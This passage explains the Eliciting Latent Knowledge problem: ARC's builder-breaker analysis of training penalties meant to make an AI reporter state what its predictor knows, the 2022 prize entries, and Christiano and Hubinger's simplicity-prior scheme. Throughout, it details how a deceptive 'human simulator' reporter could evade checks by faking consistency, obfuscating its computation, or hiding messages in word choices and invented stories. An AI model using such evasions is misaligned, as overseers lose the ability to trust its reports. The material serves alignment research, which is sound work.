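*Z*\* = argmax over *Z* of [ Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *Z*) + log *P*(*Z*) ]

The first term measures how well a person following the instructions would predict the labels, and the second measures how plausible the person found the instructions beforehand. Suppose both husky rules predict the labels equally well, so that their first terms cancel. If a person gives the description of the dog a prior probability of one in a hundred and the pixel rule one in a million, the description scores higher by log(10,000), or about 9.2 in natural logarithms.

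The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate instructions are and how likely various labels are under them. Developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search looks for the instructions with the highest total score. The developers collect new judgements as the search moves on, so that the models are always imitating people on the kind of instructions under consideration.
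3. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photos.
4. A network learns from that sample and labels the rest.

A person decides what to do about grass, so the network only has to imitate that person on photos like the ones it will see.

In the vault example, *Z* is a change to the human's Bayes net, and the data are videos. The search looks for the change that lets people, working with assistants, best predict what the camera will show. An operator adopts the new net, runs the vault and labels the results. If the search can find whatever gradient descent would have found with the same compute, the labels will cover tampering that the assistants could never have explained. A reporter limited to what the assistants could teach will then get those scenes wrong.

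Christiano and colleagues hoped that the best change would add transistors to the human's net and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that forecasts best may have no node for either, or it may keep the nodes but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. The operator could then forecast the footage very well and still be unable to use the new net to tell whether the diamond was there. To label the scene, people would have to go back to the older concepts that humans understand, and a reporter that reasons with those concepts would again match every label.

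This failure depends on the budget too. Given enough time, people could presumably study the unfamiliar net until they understood it, or build an equally good one that they understood from the start. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of the universe from aliens who are simulating it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules unaided, but with the code running and a renderer showing people walking around, they might need only a few years to find out which parts correspond to everyday things. The right answer might be obvious once someone thought of it. If people could specify how they would recognize the right answer in any net, they could turn that into a loss function and train a reporter with it. Christiano and colleagues could not specify this, so the original problem remained unsolved.

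The scheme has problems even before anyone applies it to a missing diamond. Barnes doubts that plain text could hold everything a vision model knows, and considers using a neural network with written notes on its parts as *Z* instead. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears. But if someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", the annotated network fits the training photos just as well, so people have to notice that the supposed husky detector ignores ears and tails. *notes on learning the prior* adds that a person may need only a small part of a huge *Z* to label one photo, but has to judge all of it to estimate *P*(*Z*). Geoffrey Irving, another researcher who worked on the idea, thought *Z* would probably be the weights of a network, so people would again have to try to interpret the network.

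### What an ontology mismatch might look like

The standard illustration comes from physics. People describe the world in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI describes it only in terms of atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for building examples but unlikely to occur. They add that science may be unusually good at tracing how new structures make up old ones, so a clean difference of this kind might be one of the easier ones to bridge.

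The AI's concepts could also be more abstract than ours. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about memes and societies, without reference to what any individual wants or believes. It would still be very good at predicting what individuals say, since that appears in the data, and a human simulator needs exactly this ability.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of human ones. For instance, an AI might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world. The group pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognize some structures but not a great deal of the rest. They thought these models might use mostly human concepts that nobody had yet found, but thought it equally possible that some of the thinking was alien and had no short explanation.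 They estimated that the mismatch accounted for anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of getting an AI to report what it knows.

### Forcing the predictor to use human concepts

The Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not be enough, so it asked contestants for losses that depend on a model's internal structure as well as its answers. It allowed that it could be wrong, most plausibly because someone might find a way to use the AI itself to help compute the loss, so that cheating would take too much computation.

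One reader proposed preventing the mismatch by adding a term to the predictor's training objective that rewards it when people who examine its insides find them easy to understand. A network with recognizable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one without them. ARC replied that this could make the predictor uncompetitive, because if the most efficient way to forecast is incomprehensible, a developer who leaves out the term gets a better predictor. ARC granted that the proposal might work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed to accept it.

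The reader objected that penalties on the reporter also push training away from a solution that takes little compute towards one that takes more, and asked why that was acceptable. ARC answered that the penalties increase the reporter's compute, whereas restricting the predictor's concepts could remove the ones that make its forecasts good. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute adds only another 10% of the predictor's. This answer relies on the reporter needing little compute, which ARC described as a hope.

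ARC also objected that nobody knew how to write the term. Rewarding a network for having interesting neurons may produce neurons that look interesting but have little to do with how it makes forecasts. To defend the proposal in the worst case, a builder would have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs equally well.

Another suggestion was to make parts of the network communicate in ordinary language and have people check that the messages make sense. ARC thought this could be safe if developers optimized each part to carry out a process they understood, though the system would then have roughly the same limits as debate. If developers instead optimized the messages for good results, people might be able to read every message and still not know why the results were good.

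## Checking penalties on the reporter on a Bayes net

Better labels did not rule out every version of the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues also tried to tell the two reporters apart by how they compute their answers. They add a penalty to the reporter's training objective:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss measures how bad a person finds the answers. The penalty measures some property of the reporter's parameters or computation, and λ is its weight. The pseudocode sets λ to 0.1, but with perfect labels the value hardly matters, because both reporters have an answer loss of zero and the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss. If wrong labels give the direct translator an answer loss of 0.002, its penalty has to be more than 0.02 lower than the other reporter's for its total loss to be lower.

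The penalties also need a more definite predictor. Christiano and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that represents what happened in a scene as a list of numbers *z* and produces the footage from *z*. One step of training the reporter then goes like this:

1. Take a scene: the start of the video, the action sequence and the rest of the video.
2. Have a person pose a question that they think has a clear answer.
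3. Draw a *z* from the predictor's beliefs about what happened, given the whole scene.
4. Have the reporter answer the question from *z*.
5. Add λ × penalty to the loss that the person gives the answer.

For each penalty, the breaker looks for a pair of Bayes nets on which the human simulator comes out cheaper.

### Complexity

The simplest penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters θ:

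penalty = ‖θ‖²

It stands in for any measure of complexity, since Christiano and colleagues expect the same counterexample to defeat them all. A human simulator has to contain the human's entire net, a procedure for inference in it and a way to read off the footage. The direct translator only needs the location of each human concept in the predictor, not how the concepts affect one another. Developers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of the human's net. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

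The breaker replies by making the predictor's net very big. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's net, so it stays the same, while the direct translator's can keep growing. For example, the predictor might model the world in terms of low-level physics, while the reporter has to say how many people are in the room. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, and each layer between the human's model and the AI's adds 3 million bits to the translator. With rigid bodies, molecules and atoms in between, the translator takes 9 million bits, so a complexity penalty favors it. Adding a layer of fields below the atoms brings the translator to 12 million bits, and the penalty then favors the human simulator.

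Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't very realistic and can't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect, and they work out an exact version in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells.

### Computing time

A second option is to penalize slow answers:

penalty = time the reporter takes to answer the question from *z*

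In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's architecture, because gradient descent needs a penalty that varies smoothly with the parameters. The human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred.

A very big net is a problem here too. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any answer may require looking at many of them, which is slow even if each takes little work. If the human simulator always took the same time, the breaker would win. But inference is hard, and the simulator only does it as well as it can. The translator reuses inference the predictor had to do anyway, and this advantage may grow with the predictor.

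The breaker therefore needs the inference problems in the training scenes to be easy. If the human simulator can solve them all exactly, the amount of computation it needs is fixed again, and a big enough net makes translation slower. Nobody can do exact inference in general. Decoding an encrypted message, for instance, would take far too long. But the direct translator probably couldn't decode it either, so such a message gives neither reporter an advantage. The builder needs scenes in which the predictor has computed the answer and a simulator could do so only with a great deal of computation. Translation must also be the most efficient way to speed up the reporter, since some other shortcut might save the simulator more time.

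This is one of the counterexamples that Christiano and colleagues considered weak. They wrote that it "offers much more hope" than all the previous ones, and they couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the direct translator a large enough advantage, though nobody had constructed one.

### Dependence on late-computed variables

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, because it needs no further computation after that. A reporter that needs the predicted footage is therefore suspect, because the direct translator should be able to read the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

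To exploit this, developers stop giving the reporter *z*. They give it the random noise ε from which the predictor generated *z*, together with the start of the video and the actions:

penalty = time the reporter takes to answer the question from ε, the start of the video and the actions

The reporter now has to recompute any variable it uses, so a variable that comes late in the predictor's calculation takes more computation. Suppose the predictor simulates a night minute by minute. A robber takes the diamond at minute 10 and puts up a screen with a picture of it, and the screen rips at minute 55. The direct translator can answer "gone" after simulating 10 minutes, but the human simulator has to simulate 55, because what a person will believe depends on the rip.

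The breaker's robber is more careful. He first tampers with the camera so it always shows the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose he finishes with the camera at minute 5 and decides whether to steal at minute 40. After 5 minutes it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but finding out whether it is safe requires simulating another 35 minutes.

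A bad reporter can exploit this by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. Training can favour this rule even if every label is correct. Suppose that in one training scene the robber tampers with the camera but leaves without the diamond, so the correct label is "there". The bad reporter gives that answer after 5 minutes of simulation, while the direct translator takes 40.

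This reporter still contains something like a direct translator, because in ordinary scenes it looks for arguments about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if developers knew all the shortcuts needed for a good score on the penalty, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, and then discard the shortcuts. Developers can't list the shortcuts in advance, but people might find them by imitative generalisation. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for bad reporters to contain a translator in this way.

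### Working with many different predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To check whether a diamond is in the room, it might test whether node 38 and node 187 are equal. In a rearranged predictor, those nodes would mean something else and the translator's answers would be meaningless. The human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. A penalty on the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with would therefore penalize the human simulator more than the direct translator.

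Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the pseudocode looks for a simpler predictor that would suit the reporter equally well. For a candidate predictor *p* and a reporter *r*, let

*L*(*p*) = inconsistency(*p*, *r*) + ‖*p*‖²

To measure the inconsistency, the candidate makes up a scene, the reporter answers a question about it, and a person judges whether the answer fits the footage. Gradient descent then starts from the real predictor and searches for the alternative with the lowest *L*. The penalty is

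penalty = *L*(real predictor) − *L*(alternative) + ‖*r*‖²

The difference between the first two terms is the part of the predictor's complexity that the reporter doesn't account for. A direct translator reveals a lot about how the predictor works, so its parameters describe part of the predictor as well as the translation.

Here are made-up figures for two predictors. The third reporter in each group is a human simulator that has memorized the predictor and outputs nonsense when given a different one.

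| Predictor's complexity | Reporter | Reporter's complexity | Simplest predictor that suits it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | direct translator | 40 | 95 | 45 |
| 100 | human simulator | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 100 | human simulator with check | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 20 | direct translator | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | human simulator | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | human simulator with check | 30 | 20 | 30 |

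For the complex predictor, the direct translator wins easily, even though it is four times as complex as the human simulator. But it wins only because the penalty includes the reporter's own complexity. If developers instead combined the first two terms with a penalty on computing time, the third reporter would beat the direct translator, because it suits exactly one predictor and a few random spot checks take hardly any time.

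For the simple predictor, the direct translator loses to both simulators. This method can add at most the predictor's whole complexity, here 20, to a simulator's penalty, and the translator needs an advantage of more than 30. The breaker therefore wants a net with a huge number of nodes and a short description. Low-level physics is an example, because a great many atoms all obey the same few laws.

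A real predictor would also have to represent the starting conditions, including that the room may contain people, and these take a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work. Both reporters reveal how people answer questions and so account for the human part of the predictor equally well, which means any difference between them would have to come from the rest of the predictor. They add that the question isn't completely settled.

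They also suggest compressing the reporter. If the predictor models the world as quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is a rare configuration of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. A search would then find the configuration that fits. This could keep the translator's description short even when the predictor's is also short, provided that the search is limited to a family of functions that excludes the human simulator. It isn't clear that anyone can specify such a family.

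### Inconsistency across inputs

All the penalties so far look at how a reporter computes its answers. People could also compare its answers across many scenes, looking for patterns that no single answer would reveal. They might notice two nearly identical scenes in which the reporter admits to tampering only where a person could have seen it. The general procedure is:

1. Choose a quantity, such as whether anyone tampered with the camera, and list its possible values.
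2. Have the predictor generate many scenes, and count how often the reporter gives each value.
3. Have a person judge how implausible those frequencies would be if the reporter were translating honestly.

penalty = implausibility of the frequencies

The human simulator works out the most convincing story for each scene separately. To keep its stories consistent, it would have to consider other scenes too, without knowing which ones people will compare. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak checker who questions powerful witnesses. Two witnesses who can't communicate can convince the checker of many more truths than one witness can, because coordinating a false story is so hard for them.

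### A correlation that gives the human simulator away

In an example of a suspicious pattern from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property X. They might, for instance, access one location in the computer's memory over and over, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this effect, and given X it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence. People can notice X but don't know that it matters, so they assign each event a 1% chance.

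Suppose that both models treat the two events as independent, and that the diamond looks safe if at least one of them happens. The chance that it looks safe is then

- predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.4951
- human: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

The direct translator reports the predictor's beliefs, so it gives "both" a chance of 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49%. The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation from the human. The diamond looks safe in 49.51% of its scenes, and it divides those scenes among the explanations as a person would. Given that the diamond looks safe, a person gives "both" a chance of 0.0001 / 0.0199, or 0.50%, and each event alone a chance of 0.0099 / 0.0199, or 49.7%. Multiplying these chances by 0.4951 gives the right-hand column.

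| What the reporter says happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| defence only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

The human simulator reports tampering in 24.9% of scenes and a successful defence in 24.9%. If the two were independent, it would report both in 6.2% of scenes, but it does so in only 0.25%. The correlation is about −0.32, compared with zero for the direct translator. Either event alone would explain a safe-looking diamond, so a person who sees one has little reason to infer that two unlikely events both happened.

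Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the human simulator's "both", but that is the probability given that the diamond looks safe. The method in their footnote requires multiplying it by about one half, which makes the negative correlation slightly stronger.

The size and direction of the correlation follow from a short formula. Let *p* and *q* be the human's probabilities for tampering and defence given X, ℓ the human's probability that the diamond looks safe, and *a* the predictor's. Under the human simulator,

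*P*(both) − *P*(tampering) × *P*(defence) = (*a* *pq* / ℓ) × (1 − *a*/ℓ)

If people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, *a* is greater than ℓ and the result is negative. If they overestimate it, the result is positive. If they get it right, the pattern disappears. Whoever runs the check can tell which case applies by counting how often the diamond looks safe in a sample of scenes with property X, and can then penalize a correlation in that direction.

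The events might not be independent in reality, for example if the vault has the resources for only one of them. An honest reporter would then also show a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues expect the human simulator's correlation to be even more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

### Faking consistency

A bad reporter can pass this check by adjusting its answers. It starts with the human simulator's distribution, finds pairs of events whose correlation would look suspicious under the check, and shifts its answers to offset that correlation without changing what it says about the footage. In the example, it could report both tampering and defence in 8.4% of scenes and each alone in 20.6%. Each would then occur in about 29% of scenes, and since 29% of 29% is about 8.4%, the two would be uncorrelated. The answers are still badly wrong,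 because the predictor gives a successful defence only a 1% chance.

The reporter could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether that would make this kind of penalty unworkable.

Cheating also has to be fast. Most of the work involves only the human's net, but the reporter must determine whether people over- or underestimate the chance that the diamond looks safe. It could do so by running the predictor on several scenes, but that takes a lot of computation. The breaker therefore assumes that a model of intermediate size already corrects the human's mistake. If the human's net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, a thousand runs of the intermediate model require computation of 2,000*N*, which is still negligible next to the predictor.

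The general argument is less definite. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth, but people usually also need to prefer simple explanations to choose among consistent stories. They argued that the effort needed to cheat may not grow with the predictor. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might well give direct translation a large advantage in speed. They also hoped to distinguish the reporters by the reasons for their consistency, though they couldn't yet say precisely what a reason is.

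Christiano and colleagues first thought the core problem was finding any loss at all that prefers the direct translator. By the end of their report, they believed that several penalties could deal with the simplest counterexamples, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. If they had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties, architectures and data, and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. A faulty reporter will probably repeat what a person would say, so even a single alarm deserves attention. This stops working if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

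### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for better strategies. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the time the contest closed in February 2022, it had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of them won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

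To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample published so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC published a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals. ARC found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, though several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

Many of the replies assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation. If the simulator needs 10 units and the translator 1,000, the breaker can use up to 990 units on tricks to get past a new penalty. Those replies may fail if the gap is not that large in real networks.

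**Rewarding varied answers.** The human simulator must give the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. These proposals earned only honorable mentions. The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers vary without tracking what happened.

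**Detecting a model of human beliefs.** Other entrants wanted to penalize a reporter if its internal state helps another network predict what people will believe. An obfuscated human simulator could avoid this penalty by doing the same calculation in a scrambled form that nobody can easily adapt to another task. In 2022 many researchers thought it plausible that cryptography could scramble programs in general this way, and ARC noted that much weaker scrambling would be enough here. The penalty itself would push training toward this contrived form, because a readable simulator would be penalized more than a scrambled one.

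**Helping another AI.** Sixteen of the winning entries trained a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarded the reporter when the second AI did well. Random answers don't help the second AI. But a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The better entries removed the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other.

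The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then supposed that the reporter encodes its message by choosing one of the complete stories that a person would accept. It could, for example, make up what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many questions unanswered, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC granted that the reporter might not be able to encode messages this way in a reasonable time, but counted that as a substantive extra assumption.

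**Penalizing sudden changes.** One winning entry tried to penalize the abrupt jumps in the human simulator's answers that Christiano had noticed in 2021. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. At the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, and the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "there". The difficulty was again defining when two of the predictor's states are close. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but makes it describe a very different world, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

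**Restricting what the reporter sees.** Six winning entries limited how many parts of the predictor the reporter can use. If the reporter chooses the parts itself, the careful robber defeats the proposal again, because a few variables may show what people will believe before any show the truth. Developers could fix the parts in advance, but a predictor that keeps a running list of facts may store the facts about the diamond in a different place each time. They could also choose the parts at random for many reporters, hoping that some get enough parts for translation but too few for simulation. That will almost never happen if simulation needs far fewer parts than translation.

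Two more winners suggested compressing the predictor's state until it was enough to answer a set of questions but not to reproduce the footage. The most compact way to do this may be to work out what a person would answer and store only that. ARC wasn't sure this is computationally feasible, and agreed that the proposal makes things harder for a bad reporter.

**Intervening on the predictor.** Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed using the reporter to define experiments on the predictor:

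1. A person asks what would have followed if the answer to some question had been different, for example if the diamond had been gone at midnight.
2. The system finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the change.
4. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers make sense together.

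With a direct translator, the change should affect the predictor's representation of the diamond, and later events should follow from the diamond's absence. With a human simulator, altering one frame of the footage might be enough, and the diamond would then reappear without explanation.

The procedure works best if each answer depends on a few fixed variables, but ARC doubted that this would hold in general. If it doesn't, the reporter can treat one small part of the predictor as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration into a description of the imagined event and simulates a human who has been told about that event. Writing such a code takes a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model, so the search for the smallest change selects the code, and the reporter's later answers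 all make sense.

**Training a sequence of reporters.** Three winning entries started with a weak predictor, for which direct translation may be the simplest option, and gradually strengthened it. They penalized only the change from each reporter to the next, on the theory that updating an honest reporter is a smaller change than replacing it with a dishonest one. The Alignment Research Center compared this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system made honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of forecasting and at first gives it very little weight. An honest reporter would need a complete translator for the new method from the start, however small the weight. Adding a human simulator for that part alone would be a smaller change, so training would produce a reporter that is honest about only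 some of what the predictor knows.

**Thinking through a human's net.** Another proposal requires the predictor to hand over part of its inference to a second AI. The predictor runs for a while, and then the reporter translates its state into the human's net. The second AI continues the inference there, perhaps better than any person could, and the reporter translates the result back for the predictor to use. The second AI could do some useful work if the reporter translated honestly, but with a human simulator it would waste time repeating inference that the simulator had already done.

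ARC replied that there may be better ways to use the second AI. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe a world in which a computer in the corner is running that calculation and everything depends on its output. The second AI then spends its time working out what the computer will print. This helps the predictor a lot, even though the description has almost nothing to do with what is happening in the vault.

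Some entrants wanted to reward reporters for being useful to people, for example by helping them predict the rest of a video. This favours the human simulator, because it looks at the forecast footage first and then describes a world in which a person would expect exactly that footage. Others wanted to train reporters in simulations where the true answers are known. ARC thought it would be too difficult to build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. If developers also trained the predictor on the real world to keep it competitive, a reporter that translated honestly in simulation might not do so outside it.

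## Checking a simplicity prior on a logic engine

Earlier in 2021, before the ARC report used Bayes nets, Christiano worked with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, on a different remedy, which they tried on a logic engine. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) considers only models that fit every label, so training selects the one with the highest prior. Under a simplicity prior, that is the model with the shortest description. The builder therefore has to propose a prior under which an honest model can be described in as few bits as any rival, and the breaker looks for a rival that needs fewer.

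### Two ways to read an answer from the same deductions

In this test case, the model receives an input, such as camera footage, and a question. It turns the input into axioms and deduces statements from them. An output head then reads the deduced statements and produces the answer.

The direct translator, *f*⁺, is a head that converts the question into a logical statement, checks what the engine has deduced about it, and converts the result back into ordinary language. The human simulator, *f*⁻, treats the question as a string of characters. It searches for a deduction of the form "the human answers A to question Q about input X" and outputs A.

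Suppose the axioms for the vault say that a thief covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond, and include some facts about how a guard called Lee interprets footage. The engine deduces that the diamond is gone, that the footage shows a diamond, and that Lee answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there. *f*⁺ answers "no" and *f*⁻ answers "yes", whereas both answer "yes" on a night without a theft.

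*f*⁻ can be very short because it only needs a way to find what Lee says, which takes no knowledge of English. *f*⁺ needs a complete mapping between the engine's internal language and English.

But *f*⁺ may not be more complex than *f*⁻. A world model that includes people must include a lot about how they use language, and *f*⁺ could reuse that information. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would eliminate the whole difference, but he describes two situations in which it wouldn't. The engine might model people as networks of neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meanings of words. Or it might contain a convenient model of how people use language that also includes their mistakes, in which case a head that copied it would copy the mistakes and behave just like *f*⁻. The rest of the analysis assumes that *f*⁺ is more complex. That is reasonable for a worst case, but it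 leaves open how often the problem arises.

### How the honest head can pay for itself

A model with *f*⁺ describes language twice, once in the head and once in its model of people. Christiano's idea was to use the first description to shorten the second. His model has both heads, and its parameters come in two groups, θ₁ and θ₂. The prior corresponds to this procedure:

1. Draw θ₁ from a simplicity prior. In the intended model, θ₁ contains both heads and the whole world model except for a gap where the model of people should go.
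2. Draw θ₂ from a simplicity prior that has access to θ₁, and keep redrawing until the two heads agree on every question in the training data. In the intended model, θ₂ is the model of people.
3. Keep the result only if its answers match the labels.

The redrawing saves bits. If *f*⁺ uses English correctly, a randomly drawn model of people will almost never agree with it, because the people in a random model talk nonsense. Suppose that one draw in 2⁹⁰⁰ agrees. Discarding all the others makes each remaining candidate 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable, which is equivalent to shortening its description by 900 bits.

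Now suppose that the world model takes 5,000 bits without people, the model of people 2,000, *f*⁻ 50 and *f*⁺ 800. A plain human simulator costs 7,050 bits. The honest model needs *f*⁻ as well, to compare the heads, so it costs 7,850 bits before the saving and 6,950 after it. It wins by 100 bits. In general, the honest model wins if

cost(*f*⁺) < −log₂ *P*(the heads agree, given θ₁)

Hubinger approximates the right-hand side by the number of bits needed to specify the simplest model of people that makes the heads agree. The true saving can be smaller than this but never larger. If 1,024 different models of people made the heads agree and each took 900 bits to specify, the saving would be 890 bits.

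A reader objected that requiring two heads to give identical outputs seemed no different from having one head and copying it. Hubinger agreed that the requirement would achieve nothing if the procedure drew all the parameters in one step. With two steps, θ₁ can set a condition that θ₂ must satisfy, and the prior penalizes only the complexity of stating the condition.

The 100-bit advantage is optimistic. One way to make the heads agree is to build the honest translation into the model of people, so the saving probably can't be much larger than the number of bits needed to specify *f*⁺. Hubinger was content to aim for a tie. Christiano planned to break the tie separately, by adding scenes that an ordinary observer gets wrong but a more careful labeling process gets right.

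### Splitting the parameters differently

This accounting assumes that dividing the parameters between θ₁ and θ₂ adds no complexity. Christiano's own version measured complexity by the sum of the squared parameters, which favours spreading a computation evenly over both groups. A value of 2 stored in one place adds 4 to the sum, while two values of 1 add only 2. The prior therefore biases training against the intended division, in which the model of people is in one group and nearly everything else is in the other.

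Hubinger calls this bit-splitting and had no satisfactory solution. But the problem depends on how complexity is measured. If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, it is 2 either way, so there is no reason to split anything. He suggested looking for networks in which both groups can grow as large as they need to, with a penalty proportional to their size, and thought this wouldn't be too hard to build.

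### Using the discount for something else

The remaining attacks are easier to follow if a check that outputs true or false replaces the second head. The prior now redraws θ₂ until the check is true. In the intended model, the check is whether *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ agree. But the prior doesn't require that particular check, so the breaker can write a different one into θ₁ and reduce the complexity penalty on whatever that check determines about θ₂.

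The breaker's rival moves the entire world model into θ₂ and checks that its deductions are consistent. Most random sets of axioms contradict themselves, so this could save a lot of bits, and the rival still answers with *f*⁻. The builder can copy the trick by requiring both consistency and agreement. Whether that is enough depends on how much the two conditions overlap. Suppose that consistency saves 1,000 bits, and that 300 of the 900 bits that agreement would have saved are among them:

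| Model | Cost before savings | Saved by consistency | Further saving from agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 7,050 | – | – | 7,050 |
| Honest model | 7,850 | – | 900 | 6,950 |
| Human simulator with consistency check | 7,050 | 1,000 | – | 6,050 |
| Honest model with both checks | 7,850 | 1,000 | 600 | 6,250 |

The honest model now loses by 200 bits. It still has to include all 800 bits of *f*⁺, because θ₁ is drawn before any condition applies, but agreement makes up for only 600 of them once consistency has determined part of how people talk.

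Hubinger calls this the composition problem. He later sketched a prior with many rounds of drawing, so that the procedure could first settle on a consistent world model and then draw *f*⁺ with access to it. *f*⁺ might then take fewer bits to specify, for the same reason that agreement saves fewer bits. He hadn't worked out the details, and he wasn't convinced that agreement would save as many bits as *f*⁺ still needed, even with this prior.

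### Getting the training data for free

A more damaging check uses the training inputs. Suppose the first half of each video is enough to predict the second half. The breaker checks whether the world model makes that prediction. Only a very good world model passes, and one that good probably already describes how people talk. If this check alone captures all 900 bits, agreement saves nothing more and the honest model loses by 800 bits.

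This works because the prior tests the condition on the training data, so the prior contains information about the data before training has used any labels. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to Christiano's original proposal. To fix it, he proposed testing the condition on every possible input instead. In practice, a second network would have to search for inputs where the check fails, much as the two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN) compete.

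The breaker might get around this with a check that applies only to realistic inputs. But telling which videos could really occur requires knowing how the world works, so Hubinger expected such a filter to be about as complex as the world model it was meant to avoid.

A digital signature provides a cheaper filter. Suppose that the training data includes a public key and some documents that people have signed with it. Verifying a signature takes little code, so the breaker can require the world model to predict the second half of any correctly signed document from the first. What this saves depends on the network that searches for failures:

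- If the network can produce every possible signed string, including gibberish, the condition reveals nothing about real documents and saves no bits.
- If it can copy signed documents from the training data but can't sign new ones, the only documents it can test are ones that people wrote. The condition then selects world models that know how people write, and takes away part of the discount that was meant for *f*⁺.
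- If it has never seen the training data, it can't find any signed documents to test, and the attack fails.

The last option fixes the problem in theory, but Hubinger admits that it may be impossible to implement, because developers would have to train the searching network without showing it the data.

### Questions the person can't answer

In the original version, developers chose training questions that people get right. Testing every input also includes questions that people can't answer, which creates a difficulty for the honest model. If someone who speaks no German asks what a German phrase means, *f*⁺ should translate it, while *f*⁻ reports that the person doesn't know. Requiring the heads to agree there would limit the model to what the person already understands, so Hubinger lets the heads disagree whenever the person wouldn't understand the question well enough to answer it correctly.

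The exception has to depend on whether the person *should* understand. If it depended on whether the person does understand, which is determined by whether the heads agree, the condition would say only that the heads agree unless they disagree. Defining the stricter exception takes extra bits, and with the 100-bit margin from before, a 150-bit definition is already too long. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but of the problems left after bit-splitting, he thought this one was the most likely to turn out not to be a problem, since it seems that a simple definition should exist.

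### People who avoid complicated situations

The breaker can also leave θ₁ as the builder wants it and tamper with the model of people in θ₂. Hubinger gives the example of someone who lives for a million years. Describing that person's behavior would presumably take many bits, and nothing in the training data depends on it. A shorter model gives people an aversion to living that long, so they never choose to. If the description takes 400 bits and the aversion takes 50, the change shortens the model by 350 bits. The heads still agree because the complicated situation never comes up, but the engine now contains a false belief about people.

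Christiano had anticipated something like this. He suggested treating the honest head's output as fixed when training adjusts the parameters to make the heads agree. Simplifying the world until every question has an easy answer would then bring no benefit in training. But he was uneasy about the change because it made the whole procedure harder to reason about.

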